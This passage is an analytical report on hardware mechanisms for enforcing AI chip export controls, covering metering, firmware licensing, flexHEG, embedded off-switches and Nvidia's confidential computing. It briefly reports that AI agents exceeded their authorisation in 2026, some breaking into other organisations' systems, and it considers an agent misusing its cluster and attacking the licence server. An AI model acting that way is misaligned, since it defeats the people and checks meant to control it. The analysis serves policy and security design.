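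Smuggling was the main concern in 2024 and remains a concern. Smugglers may also be better equipped than they are in a simple threat model. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. A business that can do this at scale could probably also remove a poorly attached tracking device. One possible defence is to pair components, so that a chip will not work with unrecognised parts.

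When the adversary is a state that openly holds diverted chips, its tools have changed more than its identity. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper, and that attackers now use machine learning to extract secrets from measurements of a chip's power use. A defence that was strong enough at tape-out may therefore be too weak a few years later, even if the designers identified the right adversary. Newer chips also have smaller features and more metal layers, which make it harder for an attacker to find the right circuit but also harder for a defender to spot an altered one. An enclosure around the finished chip would not remove a backdoor inserted during design, manufacturing or packaging. Ansari considers such a backdoor a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because it could affect a whole production run.

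A treaty partner has the same laboratories but different incentives, since being caught could end the agreement. CNAS therefore thinks that tamper-evident hardware could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the chips, with full tamper-proofing as a later goal. The critics' premise remains largely true for this adversary, because without an agreement that specifies inspections, nobody can say how often inspectors would visit or how long a cheat would have to repair the signs of tampering.

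Remote renters became much more important after 2023, but they were foreseeable. The White House order of October 2023 already required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The first designs could have included renters in their threat models, although their designers could not have known that BIS would eventually make rentals subject to licences. Renters also differ from the usual picture of an attacker, because a Chinese company that rents chips through a subsidiary pays for an ordinary service and does not tamper with the hardware. The main defence when the data centre's operator is honest is to check who owns the customer, but if the operator is complicit, the regulator again faces someone with physical access to the chips.

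The same company can be suspected in more than one role. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. On 23 November 2026, the department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. If the suspicions are correct, a mechanism that worked only against smugglers or only against renters would address only part of what a company like this does.

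Some existing hardware is better suited to policing remote renters than smugglers. The H100's trusted execution environment is weak against physical attack, but that matters less when the suspect is renting the chip from another country. An honest operator could use attestation to show which software a tenant was running on a single chip. However, Ansari reports that the H100's protected mode did not extend to work spread over several GPUs, as in a cluster.

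AI agents are the least familiar of the five. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents exceeded their authorisation, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems. CNAS defines its contexts by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery, and it is not clear that either applies to an agent. An agent that misuses the cluster it already runs on would also pass most of the checks, because the chips are in the right country, hold valid licences and belong to an approved group.

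Offline licensing might still help, since people could refuse to renew the licences for a cluster they no longer controlled. But an agent could keep using the cluster until its licences expired, which could take up to a month if each licence lasts a month. Shorter licences would reduce this risk but make ordinary customers more dependent on the licence server. That server would become an attractive target for an agent skilled at breaking into computers. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about human attackers, who might use an enforcement system to disrupt legitimate work.

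### What a meter would count

Changes in how people use chips affect metering most directly. Ansari distinguishes three architectures for a meter on the chip.

One design scatters thousands of small security blocks over the chip's surface. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip computes, and can disable the logic it guards if no new licence arrives. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks are too spread out for a single enclosure to protect them. Ansari also suspects that 40,000 transistors will be too few once designers add defences against power measurements and sudden changes in voltage.

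Another architecture, FlexHEG, places a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. All the chip's instructions and data pass through this processor, so it can record the work in detail without counting any of it twice. Engineers can protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of scattered blocks. But one successful attack would defeat the whole meter, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the chip.

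The cheapest approach would reuse the H100's existing counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, network traffic and power. Nvidia provided them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware, so Ansari rates this approach as the weakest against a determined attacker. He suggests it for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, and the enclosed processor for international agreements. The more secure approaches are generally further from ready, so a regulator who wanted a meter soon would probably get the least secure one.

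Designers still have to decide what to count, whichever architecture they choose. O'Gara and colleagues list several options from the RAND paper. Counting uses of the arithmetic units would track matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI. Traffic between chips would point to work spread over a cluster, while energy and clock cycles would only show how busy the chip was. Clock cycles are the preferred measure in one licensing proposal because they are fairly easy to record, hard to tamper with and a good proxy for the operations used in training.

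Whether operation counts remain a good proxy depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A chip can represent each number with 16 bits, or with fewer bits and less precision. The H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added 4-bit operations that run twice as fast as its 8-bit ones. Developers have also learned to train models with less precision. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic.

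Suppose a meter records how long each chip is busy and multiplies that time by the chip's 16-bit speed. A developer runs 10,000 chips for a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. The meter records 10^25 operations, which is the EU threshold. It would record the same number whichever precision the developer used.

| Arithmetic | Operations performed | Operations recorded | Share recorded | Operations performed × bits |
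|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 100% | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 50% | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 4-bit | 4 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 25% | 1.6 × 10^26 |

Mixed work falls between these cases. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of busy time spent on 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, the meter records 1/(*a* + 2*b* + 4*c*) of the operations. A developer who splits the time equally between 16-bit and 8-bit work would report two-thirds of the true total. The meter can also overcount, because a chip that counts as busy may be waiting for data. A chip running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of its maximum speed would perform 40% of the operations that the meter records.

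Whether the meter is wrong depends on the unit, as the last column of the table shows. Total processing performance, the unit in the US export rules, multiplies speed by bit length, so it comes out the same for all three kinds of arithmetic. A meter that multiplied busy time by total processing performance would need no correction for precision. But a regulator that sets its threshold in plain operations, as the EU does, could not apply it to those readings. The choice between the two units depends on whether a run with four times as many 4-bit operations produces a more capable model, and the answer may change with each new training method. Designers would do better to record the operations at each precision separately and let the regulator apply the weights.

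The change in precision also only partly supports the critics. Anyone designing a meter in January 2024 could read in Nvidia's specifications that the H100 had a faster 8-bit mode, so a meter that ignored that mode would have been a poor design even then. The later spread of 4-bit arithmetic was harder to foresee.

### Training and running models

Developers seldom publish how they divide their computing between training models and running them (inference), or how much of either they do at low precision, so nobody outside the companies can reliably measure how those proportions are changing. Suppose a meter counts 10^26 operations a month at one company, half of them for training. If customers then use the company's models four times as much, the monthly total rises to 2.5 × 10^26, while the amount of training stays the same and its share drops to 20%. A regulator who saw only the total might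 suspect a much larger training run. Even though the meter counted accurately, it would be less useful for finding the runs that the regulator cares about.

Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from the ones that score well, so a large part of the training run is inference. Ansari warns that classifiers can separate training from inference only while the two leave different traces.

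Meanwhile, a count of training operations has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Ansari collects several ways round a training threshold:

- A developer can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that falls below the threshold.
- Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training.
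- A finished model can often give better answers if it does more computing for each one, which adds nothing to the training count.
- Several providers can each host part of a run. A RAND analysis calculated that the developers of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory have divided the work into 58 pieces of 10^22.

Regulators can respond to some of these by changing the rules, for instance by counting the teacher's training towards the student's total or requiring providers to share their records. Such rules would need better information about which model each calculation belonged to, which a simple counter on the chip does not supply. FlexHEG might, because its processor has access to the instructions and data, but the FlexHEG proposal warns that early versions may support only simpler rules.

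The fixed set also does not restrict work that fits within one group. If developers get more of their progress from running models for longer, the fixed set restricts less of what a regulator might worry about. A treaty partner could comply fully while running thousands of copies of a powerful model on separate groups.

### Slow links and the fixed set

Training across slow links threatens the fixed set more directly. The fixed set provides assurance about the size of the largest training cluster, on the assumption that chips in different groups cannot usefully train a model together. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Participants in one such project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised their work only once every 38 minutes. According to another paper that Ansari cites, large-scale training can now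 work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips that it used to need.

In its 2023 request for comments, BIS raised the possibility of limiting traffic outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. By a rough calculation, that cap would hardly slow down groups that synchronise a 10-billion-parameter model every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 20 gigabytes, so a group could send a full copy in about 20 seconds, which is less than 1% of the time between synchronisations.

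If the cap applied to the group as a whole, a full copy of a model with a trillion parameters would take 2,000 seconds, or almost 88% of the 38 minutes, so the cap would be a serious obstacle. If it instead allowed each of 64 chips to send 1 gigabyte a second, together they could finish in about 31 seconds, and the cap would have almost no effect.

This calculation covers only the time needed to send data. Synchronising less often may make each round of training less effective. Each group would also need enough memory to train the whole model, unless the developer split the model between groups, which would mean exchanging data much more often. Researchers Ansari quotes are unsure whether training over slow links can keep up with the most advanced models. The fixed set could still make a very large run slower and more expensive, which may be enough for an export regulator trying to preserve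 a lead. But a treaty partner who needs assurance that no run exceeds a certain size could no longer rely on the size of the groups.

A regulator also can't keep lowering the cap, because customers need connections outside the group to load data and deliver results, and other scientific work uses fast links too. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent the largest training runs without restricting such work.

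O'Gara and colleagues also point out that if groups of chips need to exchange only occasional summaries of what they have learned, a cheat could tamper with a few chips and use them as bridges between groups. Defeating the fixed set might then take only a handful of successful attacks, whereas defeating a licence scheme on thousands of chips could require thousands. They expect better decentralised training to weaken cluster limits and workload checks most, and licensing and location verification less, since a chip's location doesn't depend on how it exchanges data.

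### Avoiding a close fit to today's chips

O'Gara and colleagues conclude that designers should not "overfit" mechanisms to the most common chips. In machine learning, an overfitted model matches its training examples so closely that it performs badly on new ones. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all started designing their own chips, and a mechanism that relies on Nvidia's own links or management software might not work in a cluster built from other companies' parts. Training methods will also change, which will change what regulators need to measure.

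For a meter, this advice suggests recording several quantities, such as memory transfers and arithmetic. A second measurement can reveal tampering with the first, and the regulator can still use it if the first becomes less informative. For groups of chips, the advice favours the adjustable cap over the fixed set. The calculation for slow links suggests that bandwidth outside the group should be adjustable too, since it can matter as much as the number of chips.

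The same paper also recommends mechanisms that can go into existing chips, which is in tension with its other advice. Such a mechanism has to use the counters, keys and firmware the chips already contain, and those differ between companies, so the design may end up closely tied to today's chips. Designers could reduce this dependence by separating the part that reads a particular chip's counters from the format in which the regulator receives the results. A new chip would then need a new reader, but the regulator could keep its records and software.

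Flexibility also makes a meter harder to secure, a problem the advice does not resolve. A programmable meter has more code for an attacker to exploit than a simple counter, and designers would have to protect each additional measurement. Flexibility is easiest to justify where the past three years have shown a need for it, as with numerical precision and links between groups, and harder to justify for workloads that nobody can yet describe.

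### Identifying the chip

Under every rule since 2022, regulators have needed to be able to tell one chip from another. An exporter's report of 700 H100s at a data centre proves little if the same 100 chips can each be counted seven times under different identities.

All four functions depend on identifying individual chips. A location check relies on a key that belongs to one chip, and a meter's reading is useful only if the regulator knows which chip produced it. In the offline licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence carries the number of the chip it is for, so an owner cannot use one licence on a thousand chips. Chips with an adjustable cap check one another's identities before they exchange data. The companies have their own reasons to want this information. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia announced in late 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud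 providers to verify where its chips are.

Identifying chips also remains useful when a rule changes from restricting shipments to restricting customers. The remote-access rule requires working out how much capacity a data centre provides to particular companies, and a reliable list of chips is a sensible starting point. The list would not identify the customers, who could still hide behind subsidiaries, but the regulator could add ownership records to it. Starting with a list of customers instead would not help the regulator find undeclared chips.

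CNAS proposed a design along these lines in 2024. A small security module on each chip would check that the firmware was genuine and up to date and, where the law required it, that the chip had a valid licence. These checks would not depend on whether the licence covered a country, a customer or a training run, so the same module could have worked under both the 2023 and 2026 rules.

The level of protection a chip will need is much less certain than the function it will need to perform. An identity key that deters a commercial data centre from making false reports may last only a few weeks in a state laboratory. Designers in 2024 could safely have assumed that regulators would want to identify chips, but they had to decide before tape-out how much area, power and money to devote to protecting the key. That decision depends on which of the five adversaries the regulator most needs to stop.

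## Can a flawed first version be corrected by updates and later chips?

Designers who misjudge the adversary may be able to correct the mistake later, because a chip maker can release new firmware within months and a new chip generation every few years. People who favour an early start accept that a first version would have faults, but argue that real use would reveal them faster than more years of study.

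### The case for starting early

CNAS proposed a staged plan in January 2024. Chip makers would first update the firmware on chips going to countries where diversion is likely, adding an early operating licence linked to the terms of the export licence. They would then make the chips tamper-evident and move towards full tamper-proofing in later generations. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close the gaps in existing chips, and expected physical protection to be the hardest part.

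Starting with firmware limits the harm an early mistake can do. The first licences would apply to exports that the government already planned to allow, so if a smuggler defeated one, the government would be no worse off than without it. Nobody would rely on the mechanism against a determined state until it had withstood testing. CNAS recommends paying outside researchers to attack it, beginning with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of chips already on sale.

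Owners also could not ignore a correction, because CNAS's security module would stop a chip whose firmware was out of date. A known vulnerability would stay open only until the next compulsory update. Makers could put the module into new chips and leave it idle, so that if a threat appeared suddenly, a government could respond without waiting years for suitable hardware.

Early use would also supply facts that critics say are missing. Even a small first deployment could show how often checks fail outside the laboratory and how customers react to those failures.

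The plan is weakest at moving from one stage to the next. Hardening a chip costs money, and customers gain little from it. CNAS therefore proposes that the Commerce Department promise companies access to future export markets if they build in specified security features. Given the changes in US policy since 2022, a chip maker might reasonably doubt that such a promise would last.

### Licensing by firmware alone

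*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) works out the first stage in detail. A licence is a small signed file that contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts up, its firmware checks the signature, records the licence number so that the owner cannot reuse the licence, and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and the chip halts at zero. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in about 5.8 days.

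The design needs three hardware features:

- Firmware verification, so that the chip runs only code signed by its maker.
- Rollback protection, usually a counter that can only go up and that holds the oldest firmware version the chip will accept.
- Memory that keeps its contents without power and that an attacker cannot easily alter, to hold the chip's identity and the record of used licences.

Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, though there are doubts about the strength of its rollback protection. Petrie could not tell how much spare secure memory the H100 has, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. The amount could limit what a regulator can do later. If a chip has 100 spare bits and each licence permanently uses one, each licence has to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. A regulator who switched to daily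 licences in an emergency would run out of bits after 100 days. The chip could instead send the regulator a fresh random request each time it starts, which needs no record of old licences but makes the system more complicated.

Petrie roughly estimates three months for a firmware proof of concept and six for a more robust version. A more secure hardware version could follow in two to four years, and Petrie argues that the firmware version would help it arrive sooner. Both could use the same licence format, legal duties and approval process, so only the protection around the check would have to change.

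That argument is convincing for the administrative work, since an agency that has issued licences for two years will have fixed many of its mistakes. It is weaker for the chip, because running a licence office does not help engineers build a tamper-proof enclosure. The continuity that Petrie values can also entrench early mistakes. If clock cycles turned out to be a poor unit, agencies and customers would already have built their systems around them by the time the hardware version arrived. Petrie chose clock cycles because the first version only has to switch chips on or off, and expects a further firmware update to add finer controls if regulators want them.

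Someone has to persuade the owners of chips already sold to install the update. Petrie suggests compelling them by law, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in later export applications. These measures would work on a cloud company that buys chips every year, but a smuggler who already has the chips would not install the update.

### A processor with changeable rules

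Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, leave more decisions open than any other proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general-purpose guarantee processor that could run any check its makers can write as a program. At first it might only report the chip's location. After an update it could also cap the computing used in a training run, or stop the run if a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could hold the power to change these rules.

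The processor would block the AI chip unless the owner installed new firmware at regular intervals, for example every three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the first versions might expire after only a month, so that bugs can be fixed quickly, with longer intervals once the firmware is stable. In the paper's basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs act as approvers. The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into the processor during assembly, and every approver must sign any change to the rules.

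Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security, and some might depend on locks, seals and cameras. If rival states later wanted to use a commercial design for a treaty, their experts would jointly review each design choice, reduce the harm from any faults, and list those faults for correction in the next generation. This is the most ambitious form of the staged argument, because it uses the first version partly to learn what an international version needs.

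In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) set an ambitious goal of large-scale readiness by 2027, because they expected developers to keep using data centres built between 2025 and 2030 for years afterwards. Like the critics, they believe early hardware lasts, but they see this as a reason to act early, since data centres built without a mechanism would last too.

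### Thousands of fixed switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a much less flexible design, which is the source of the scattered security blocks that Ansari lists as one kind of meter. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licence issuer. The issuer signs the number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

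A block could guard an operation as simple as sending data left or right. Ordinary circuits sit beside the block, so an attacker who tried to disable it would risk damaging the chip. With firmware licensing, by contrast, one successful attack on the boot process might unlock the whole chip.

Petrie's design wires the issuer's public key into the chip's circuits because someone could accidentally or deliberately misconfigure a key that the factory wrote after making the chip. This security benefit makes it harder to call a permanent key a plain mistake. But a thief who copied the matching private key could issue valid licences for as long as the chips worked. Petrie proposes dividing the private key's powers among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage.

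Petrie relies on using different methods within the same chip to guard against unforeseen attacks. Some blocks could use cryptography that should resist quantum computers, others a different method, and a few no cryptography. An attacker who broke one method would still have to defeat the others.

Using several block designs does not protect a chip if one block wrongly rejects a valid licence. All copies of a design share its faults, and the chip cannot work properly without the operations those copies control. If each of four designs had an independent 1% chance of such a fault, the chance that at least one had it would be about 3.9%. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects designers to control the risk with the methods they use for a chip's other circuits. But if those methods failed, the maker would have no obvious way to repair chips already in data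 centres.

### Nvidia's confidential computing across three generations

Governance mechanisms for AI chips have almost no history of revision, but there is a short record of revisions to the security features they would build on. Nvidia introduced confidential computing, its name for the trusted execution environment on its GPUs, with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and has revised it for Blackwell and Rubin.

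| Generation | Timing | Main addition | What Hopper chips received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Early access in July 2023, general access in February 2024 | Protection for work on one GPU | Later, a mode for eight GPUs, through new drivers and firmware |
| Blackwell | Single-GPU mode in August 2025; outside tests of protected multi-GPU work in 2026 | Encrypted links among up to eight GPUs | No link encryption in the eight-GPU mode |
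| Rubin | Announced in January 2026 | One protected area across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | None of the rack-wide protection |

Nvidia got around Hopper's original limit of one GPU with a later software update. The update added a mode that gives one customer a whole machine of eight GPUs and four switches, and it extended attestation to the switches. Owners needed new drivers and firmware but no new GPUs. To keep the machine fast, Nvidia left the links between the GPUs unencrypted, so the mode depends on one customer having all eight GPUs.

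Nvidia's Blackwell chips fixed that in hardware. The company says its B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs with encrypted links. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia had suggested it would add this, and by 2026 outside researchers were measuring its performance. However, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that encryption on four B200s reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11% to 18% and made small writes between GPUs about four times slower.

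An older weakness remained. A protected GPU cannot read the CPU's protected memory directly, so software encrypts the data and copies it through an unprotected area called a bounce buffer. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured how much this slows transfers from the CPU to the GPU:

- On an H200, the rate fell from about 55 to 10 gigabytes a second.
- On a newer B300, it fell from about 55 to 11 gigabytes a second.

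Calculations inside the B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but the machine answered users' requests 13% to 27% more slowly. The relative loss was greater on faster chips because the calculations had become faster and the protected transfers had not. These were mostly single runs on borrowed hardware, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

Software changes recovered much of the loss. Changing one setting closed 57% of the gap in one test, and a new loading program cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. An update can evidently improve a flawed design a lot when the flaw is in how software uses the circuits.

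Removing the bounce buffer requires support from other hardware as well as a new GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a protocol that lets a CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data directly, but the CPU and any switch between them must also support it. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes still listed a bounce buffer for Blackwell's single-GPU mode. This is a mild case of what David calls technical interrelatedness, since one company's improvement can't take effect until other companies supply compatible parts.

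Blackwell also introduced a gap in attestation. Several customers can now use separate groups of GPUs on the same switches, but Yin and Wang found that a customer's attestation does not cover the switches' routing tables or the program that manages them. This attestation alone therefore could not prove to a treaty partner which GPUs were connected.

Outsiders have trouble establishing even basic facts about each revision. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Blackwell encrypts the GPU's main memory, though its authors had difficulty getting a suitable chip to test. Yin and Wang say that access controls protect this memory and that it is not encrypted. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) says that Hopper's protections are hard to analyse because there are no public specifications. Commercial customers may accept this, but a rival state would want to check for itself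 that a fault had been fixed.

Rubin extends protection to an entire rack. According to VentureBeat, it is the first platform to do so across CPUs, GPUs and the links between them. The announcement came two and a half years after the first release, which is fast compared with treaties. Nvidia made all these changes for paying customers who wanted to keep their models and data private. This record shows that chip makers revise security features quickly when customers want the result, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a meter that customers would rather not have.

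### Caliptra's two versions

Caliptra shows more clearly which improvements reach old chips, because its designers publish the details. It is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own products. Microsoft started it with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. Petrie and colleagues name it as a possible starting point for the guarantee processor.

The main parts of each Caliptra version are the circuit design, the permanent boot code and the updatable firmware. *Caliptra releases*, from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that manages the project, lists which versions of these parts work together.

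| Release | Some of its additions | Can a version 1.0 chip receive them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | New commands for checking signatures and issuing certificates; faster signature circuits | The commands, but not the circuits |
| 1.2 | Approval of other code from a signed list; a later opportunity to request the chip's identity certificate | The signed list, but not the later request, which needs new boot code |
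| 2.0 | Firmware signatures that should resist quantum computers; a recovery procedure; a larger security subsystem | No |
| 2.1 | Key exchange that should resist quantum computers; key management for storage devices | No |

A chip built to version 1.0 can therefore run firmware from two releases later and gain useful functions, but the list includes no version 2 firmware for version 1 hardware. Version 2 responds to a threat that designers already knew about. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) explains that quantum computers threaten widely used public-key cryptography, and describes the new circuits that run its replacements. Version 1 chips can check an older kind of signature that should also resist quantum computers, but they cannot use the newer methods for their own firmware.

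In the release list, CHIPS Alliance also tells chip makers to use version 2.0.2 or later of the 2.0 circuits, because the boot code requires it. A company that had already made chips with version 2.0.0 would have been outside the supported combinations and could not have corrected the chips with a download.

Work on circuits takes time even before a chip maker begins its own design. The schedule in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) set the Caliptra 2.0 design freeze for October 2024 and completion of the verified version, with its boot code, for February 2025. Version 2.1 followed in October 2025 and, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), included defences against attackers who measure a chip while it uses the new cryptography.

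These releases mostly added functions, and they provide little evidence about urgent fixes. Caliptra's firmware has a security number that the project raises when it fixes a critical fault, so that chips can reject older versions. Every release on the list still has the number zero, so the list records no use of this mechanism.

### What an update cannot reach

Some of a chip's security depends on parts that nobody can change. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe immutability as one of the foundations of Nvidia's root of trust. If the boot code were rewritable, an attacker might rewrite it. But if unchangeable boot code contains an error that lets unsigned firmware run, releasing corrected firmware will not help, because the attacker does not have to run the corrected version. Such an error, like the theft of a device key, affects the chip for the rest of its life. Researchers have published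 successful attacks on trusted execution environments from several chip makers, so designers should plan for such errors.

Chips with updatable firmware can remain vulnerable even after a fix is released. Petrie (2024) notes that if a maker signs and releases a faulty version, some chips may be able to run it indefinitely. If version 5 has a fault and version 6 corrects it, a chip whose rollback counter is still at 4 will accept either. The correction is permanent only after the counter moves to 6, so a regulator needs attestation of both the counter and the running firmware.

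Requiring firmware to expire would help, but a state could still delay updating. Suppose a state installs firmware that expires after 90 days, and the approvers sign stricter rules on day 10. If the other states update on day 12, the first state can keep the old rules until day 90, so for 78 days only its chips can do what the new rules prohibit. Shorter lifetimes reduce that advantage but make every data centre more dependent on the next update arriving on time.

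The same thing can happen with whole chip generations. Nvidia still supports confidential computing on Hopper as well as on Blackwell and Rubin. A regulator that accepted attestations from all three would let a developer do its most sensitive work on the weakest of them. Refusing Hopper's attestations would prevent this, but it would hurt owners of working chips, who would probably resist. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG circuits would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from when the manufacturer starts work on them, to displace older chips in the most advanced AI work. Correcting the circuits would mean repeating much of that process.

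### Tamper resistance and ease of revision

The proposals differ most in which parts they allow to be changed. If an authorised person can correct a mechanism, an attacker who steals a signing key or fools the signature check may be able to change it too. Removing the ability to make changes blocks this attack but also prevents repairs.

| Design | Hard to change after sale | Open to change after sale |
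|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing (Petrie, 2024) | Boot code, device identity, rollback counter and amount of secure memory | Licence format, meter, regulator's public key and finer controls |
| CNAS security module | The module's circuits and physical protection | Firmware, and whether the chip needs a licence |
| FlexHEG | Enclosure and the guarantee processor's circuits | Rules, update interval, methods of checking and, if the design allows it, who approves later updates |
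| Embedded off-switches (Petrie, 2025) | The blocks, their cryptography and the issuer's public key | Who receives a licence, on what conditions and for how long |

Firmware licensing is the easiest to revise but relies on the weakest protection. Embedded off-switches rely on the strongest protection and are the hardest to revise. A regulator could still change the conditions for a licence, but not what the off-switch blocks count.

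FlexHEG tries to combine both advantages by putting a very strong enclosure around a programmable processor. Updates then depend on the people who hold the signing keys. If *k* of *n* approvers must sign an update, an attacker needs to steal *k* keys to forge one, and *n* − *k* + 1 approvers can block one by refusing to sign. Raising *k* therefore makes updates harder to forge but easier to block. With five approvers who must all sign, a forger needs all five keys, but one reluctant state can stop every correction. If only three must sign, it takes three stolen keys to forge an update and three refusals to block one.

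Aarne and Petrie reduce this problem by setting different thresholds for adopting new rules and extending old ones. All approvers must sign new rules, but a smaller number can extend the old ones, so a failed negotiation does not shut down every chip. If one signature were enough for an extension, however, a state might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly renew the old firmware for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, any two could refuse to renew the third's firmware unless it met their demands.

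A replaceable part is a compromise between circuits and firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest turning the network card, which connects an accelerator to other machines, into the guarantee processor. Companies other than the accelerator's maker might be able to build such a card, and owners could fit it to chips they already have. If the first card had a serious fault, they could replace it and keep the expensive accelerator. But a replaceable card would also make cheating easier, because someone could try to connect the accelerator without it. The card and accelerator might therefore still need a secure enclosure, and an inspector would then have to supervise every replacement.

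### Buyers who distrust changeable chips

If others can correct a mechanism after a chip is sold, they can also tighten it. The ability to change CNAS's idle security module later might reassure an export agency but alarm a foreign customer. CNAS says that its mechanisms need no secret monitoring or back doors, but a buyer also has to trust that future updates won't add them.

Even a small perceived risk that a new rule will disable a chip can make it much less attractive to buyers. A buyer who expects a chip to earn $100 a month for 48 months expects $4,800 in total. If the buyer sees a 1% chance each month that a new rule will permanently disable the chip, the expected total falls to about $3,790, a loss of 21%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate extra costs of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level political support. So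 even a design whose hardware adds almost nothing to the price could be too expensive for a buyer who distrusts the people who hold the signing keys.

States have grounds for suspicion. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose remedies including open designs, joint development, and a pair of guarantee processors made by rival blocs, with the chip locking if their results differ. In their example, duplication raises the overhead from 5% to 10%. Duplication would also slow corrections, since both blocs would have to make matching changes.

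Designers could instead limit what an update can do. A chip built only for verification could report on its work but never stop it, which would remove most of the threat to a buyer but also all direct enforcement. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a permanent baseline, which they compare to a bill of rights. It would always permit computing below a certain scale, and a chip would return to it if its rules expired. The baseline is valuable only if nobody can withdraw it, so designers would have to set the limit at the start. If training over slow links keeps improving, a limit that looked harmless when the chips were made could later allow a large training run.

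## How long would a flawed first version stay in use?

A correction to a chip's circuits applies only to chips sold after it is made. Older chips remain in data centres, and how much they matter depends on how quickly operators add new chips and how long they keep the old ones running.

### The share after replacement

Suppose that total AI computing capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year. Every chip sold for *d* years contains the flawed version, every chip sold afterwards contains its replacement, and operators never retire anything. Set total capacity at the moment of replacement to 1. Capacity was g^-d when the flawed version went on sale, so the flawed chips account for the difference, 1 - g^-d. After another *t* years that amount is the same, but total capacity has grown to g^t. The flawed version's share is therefore:

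(1 - g^-d) × g^-t

The table uses *d* = 2, which means that the flawed version was on sale for two years.

| Growth factor per year | Share at replacement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56% | 37% | 25% | 16% |
| 2.3 | 81% | 35% | 15% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| 3.3 | 91% | 28% | 8% | 3% |

Fast growth in capacity gives the flawed version a larger initial share but then dilutes that share faster, so the worst case is a boom followed by a slowdown. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year while the flawed version was on sale and 1.5-fold a year afterwards, the flawed version would make up 37% of capacity two years after sales ended and 25% after three.

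### How fast capacity is growing

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Their estimate is part of *AI chips*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the rate for 2023 at roughly sixfold. It also sees signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

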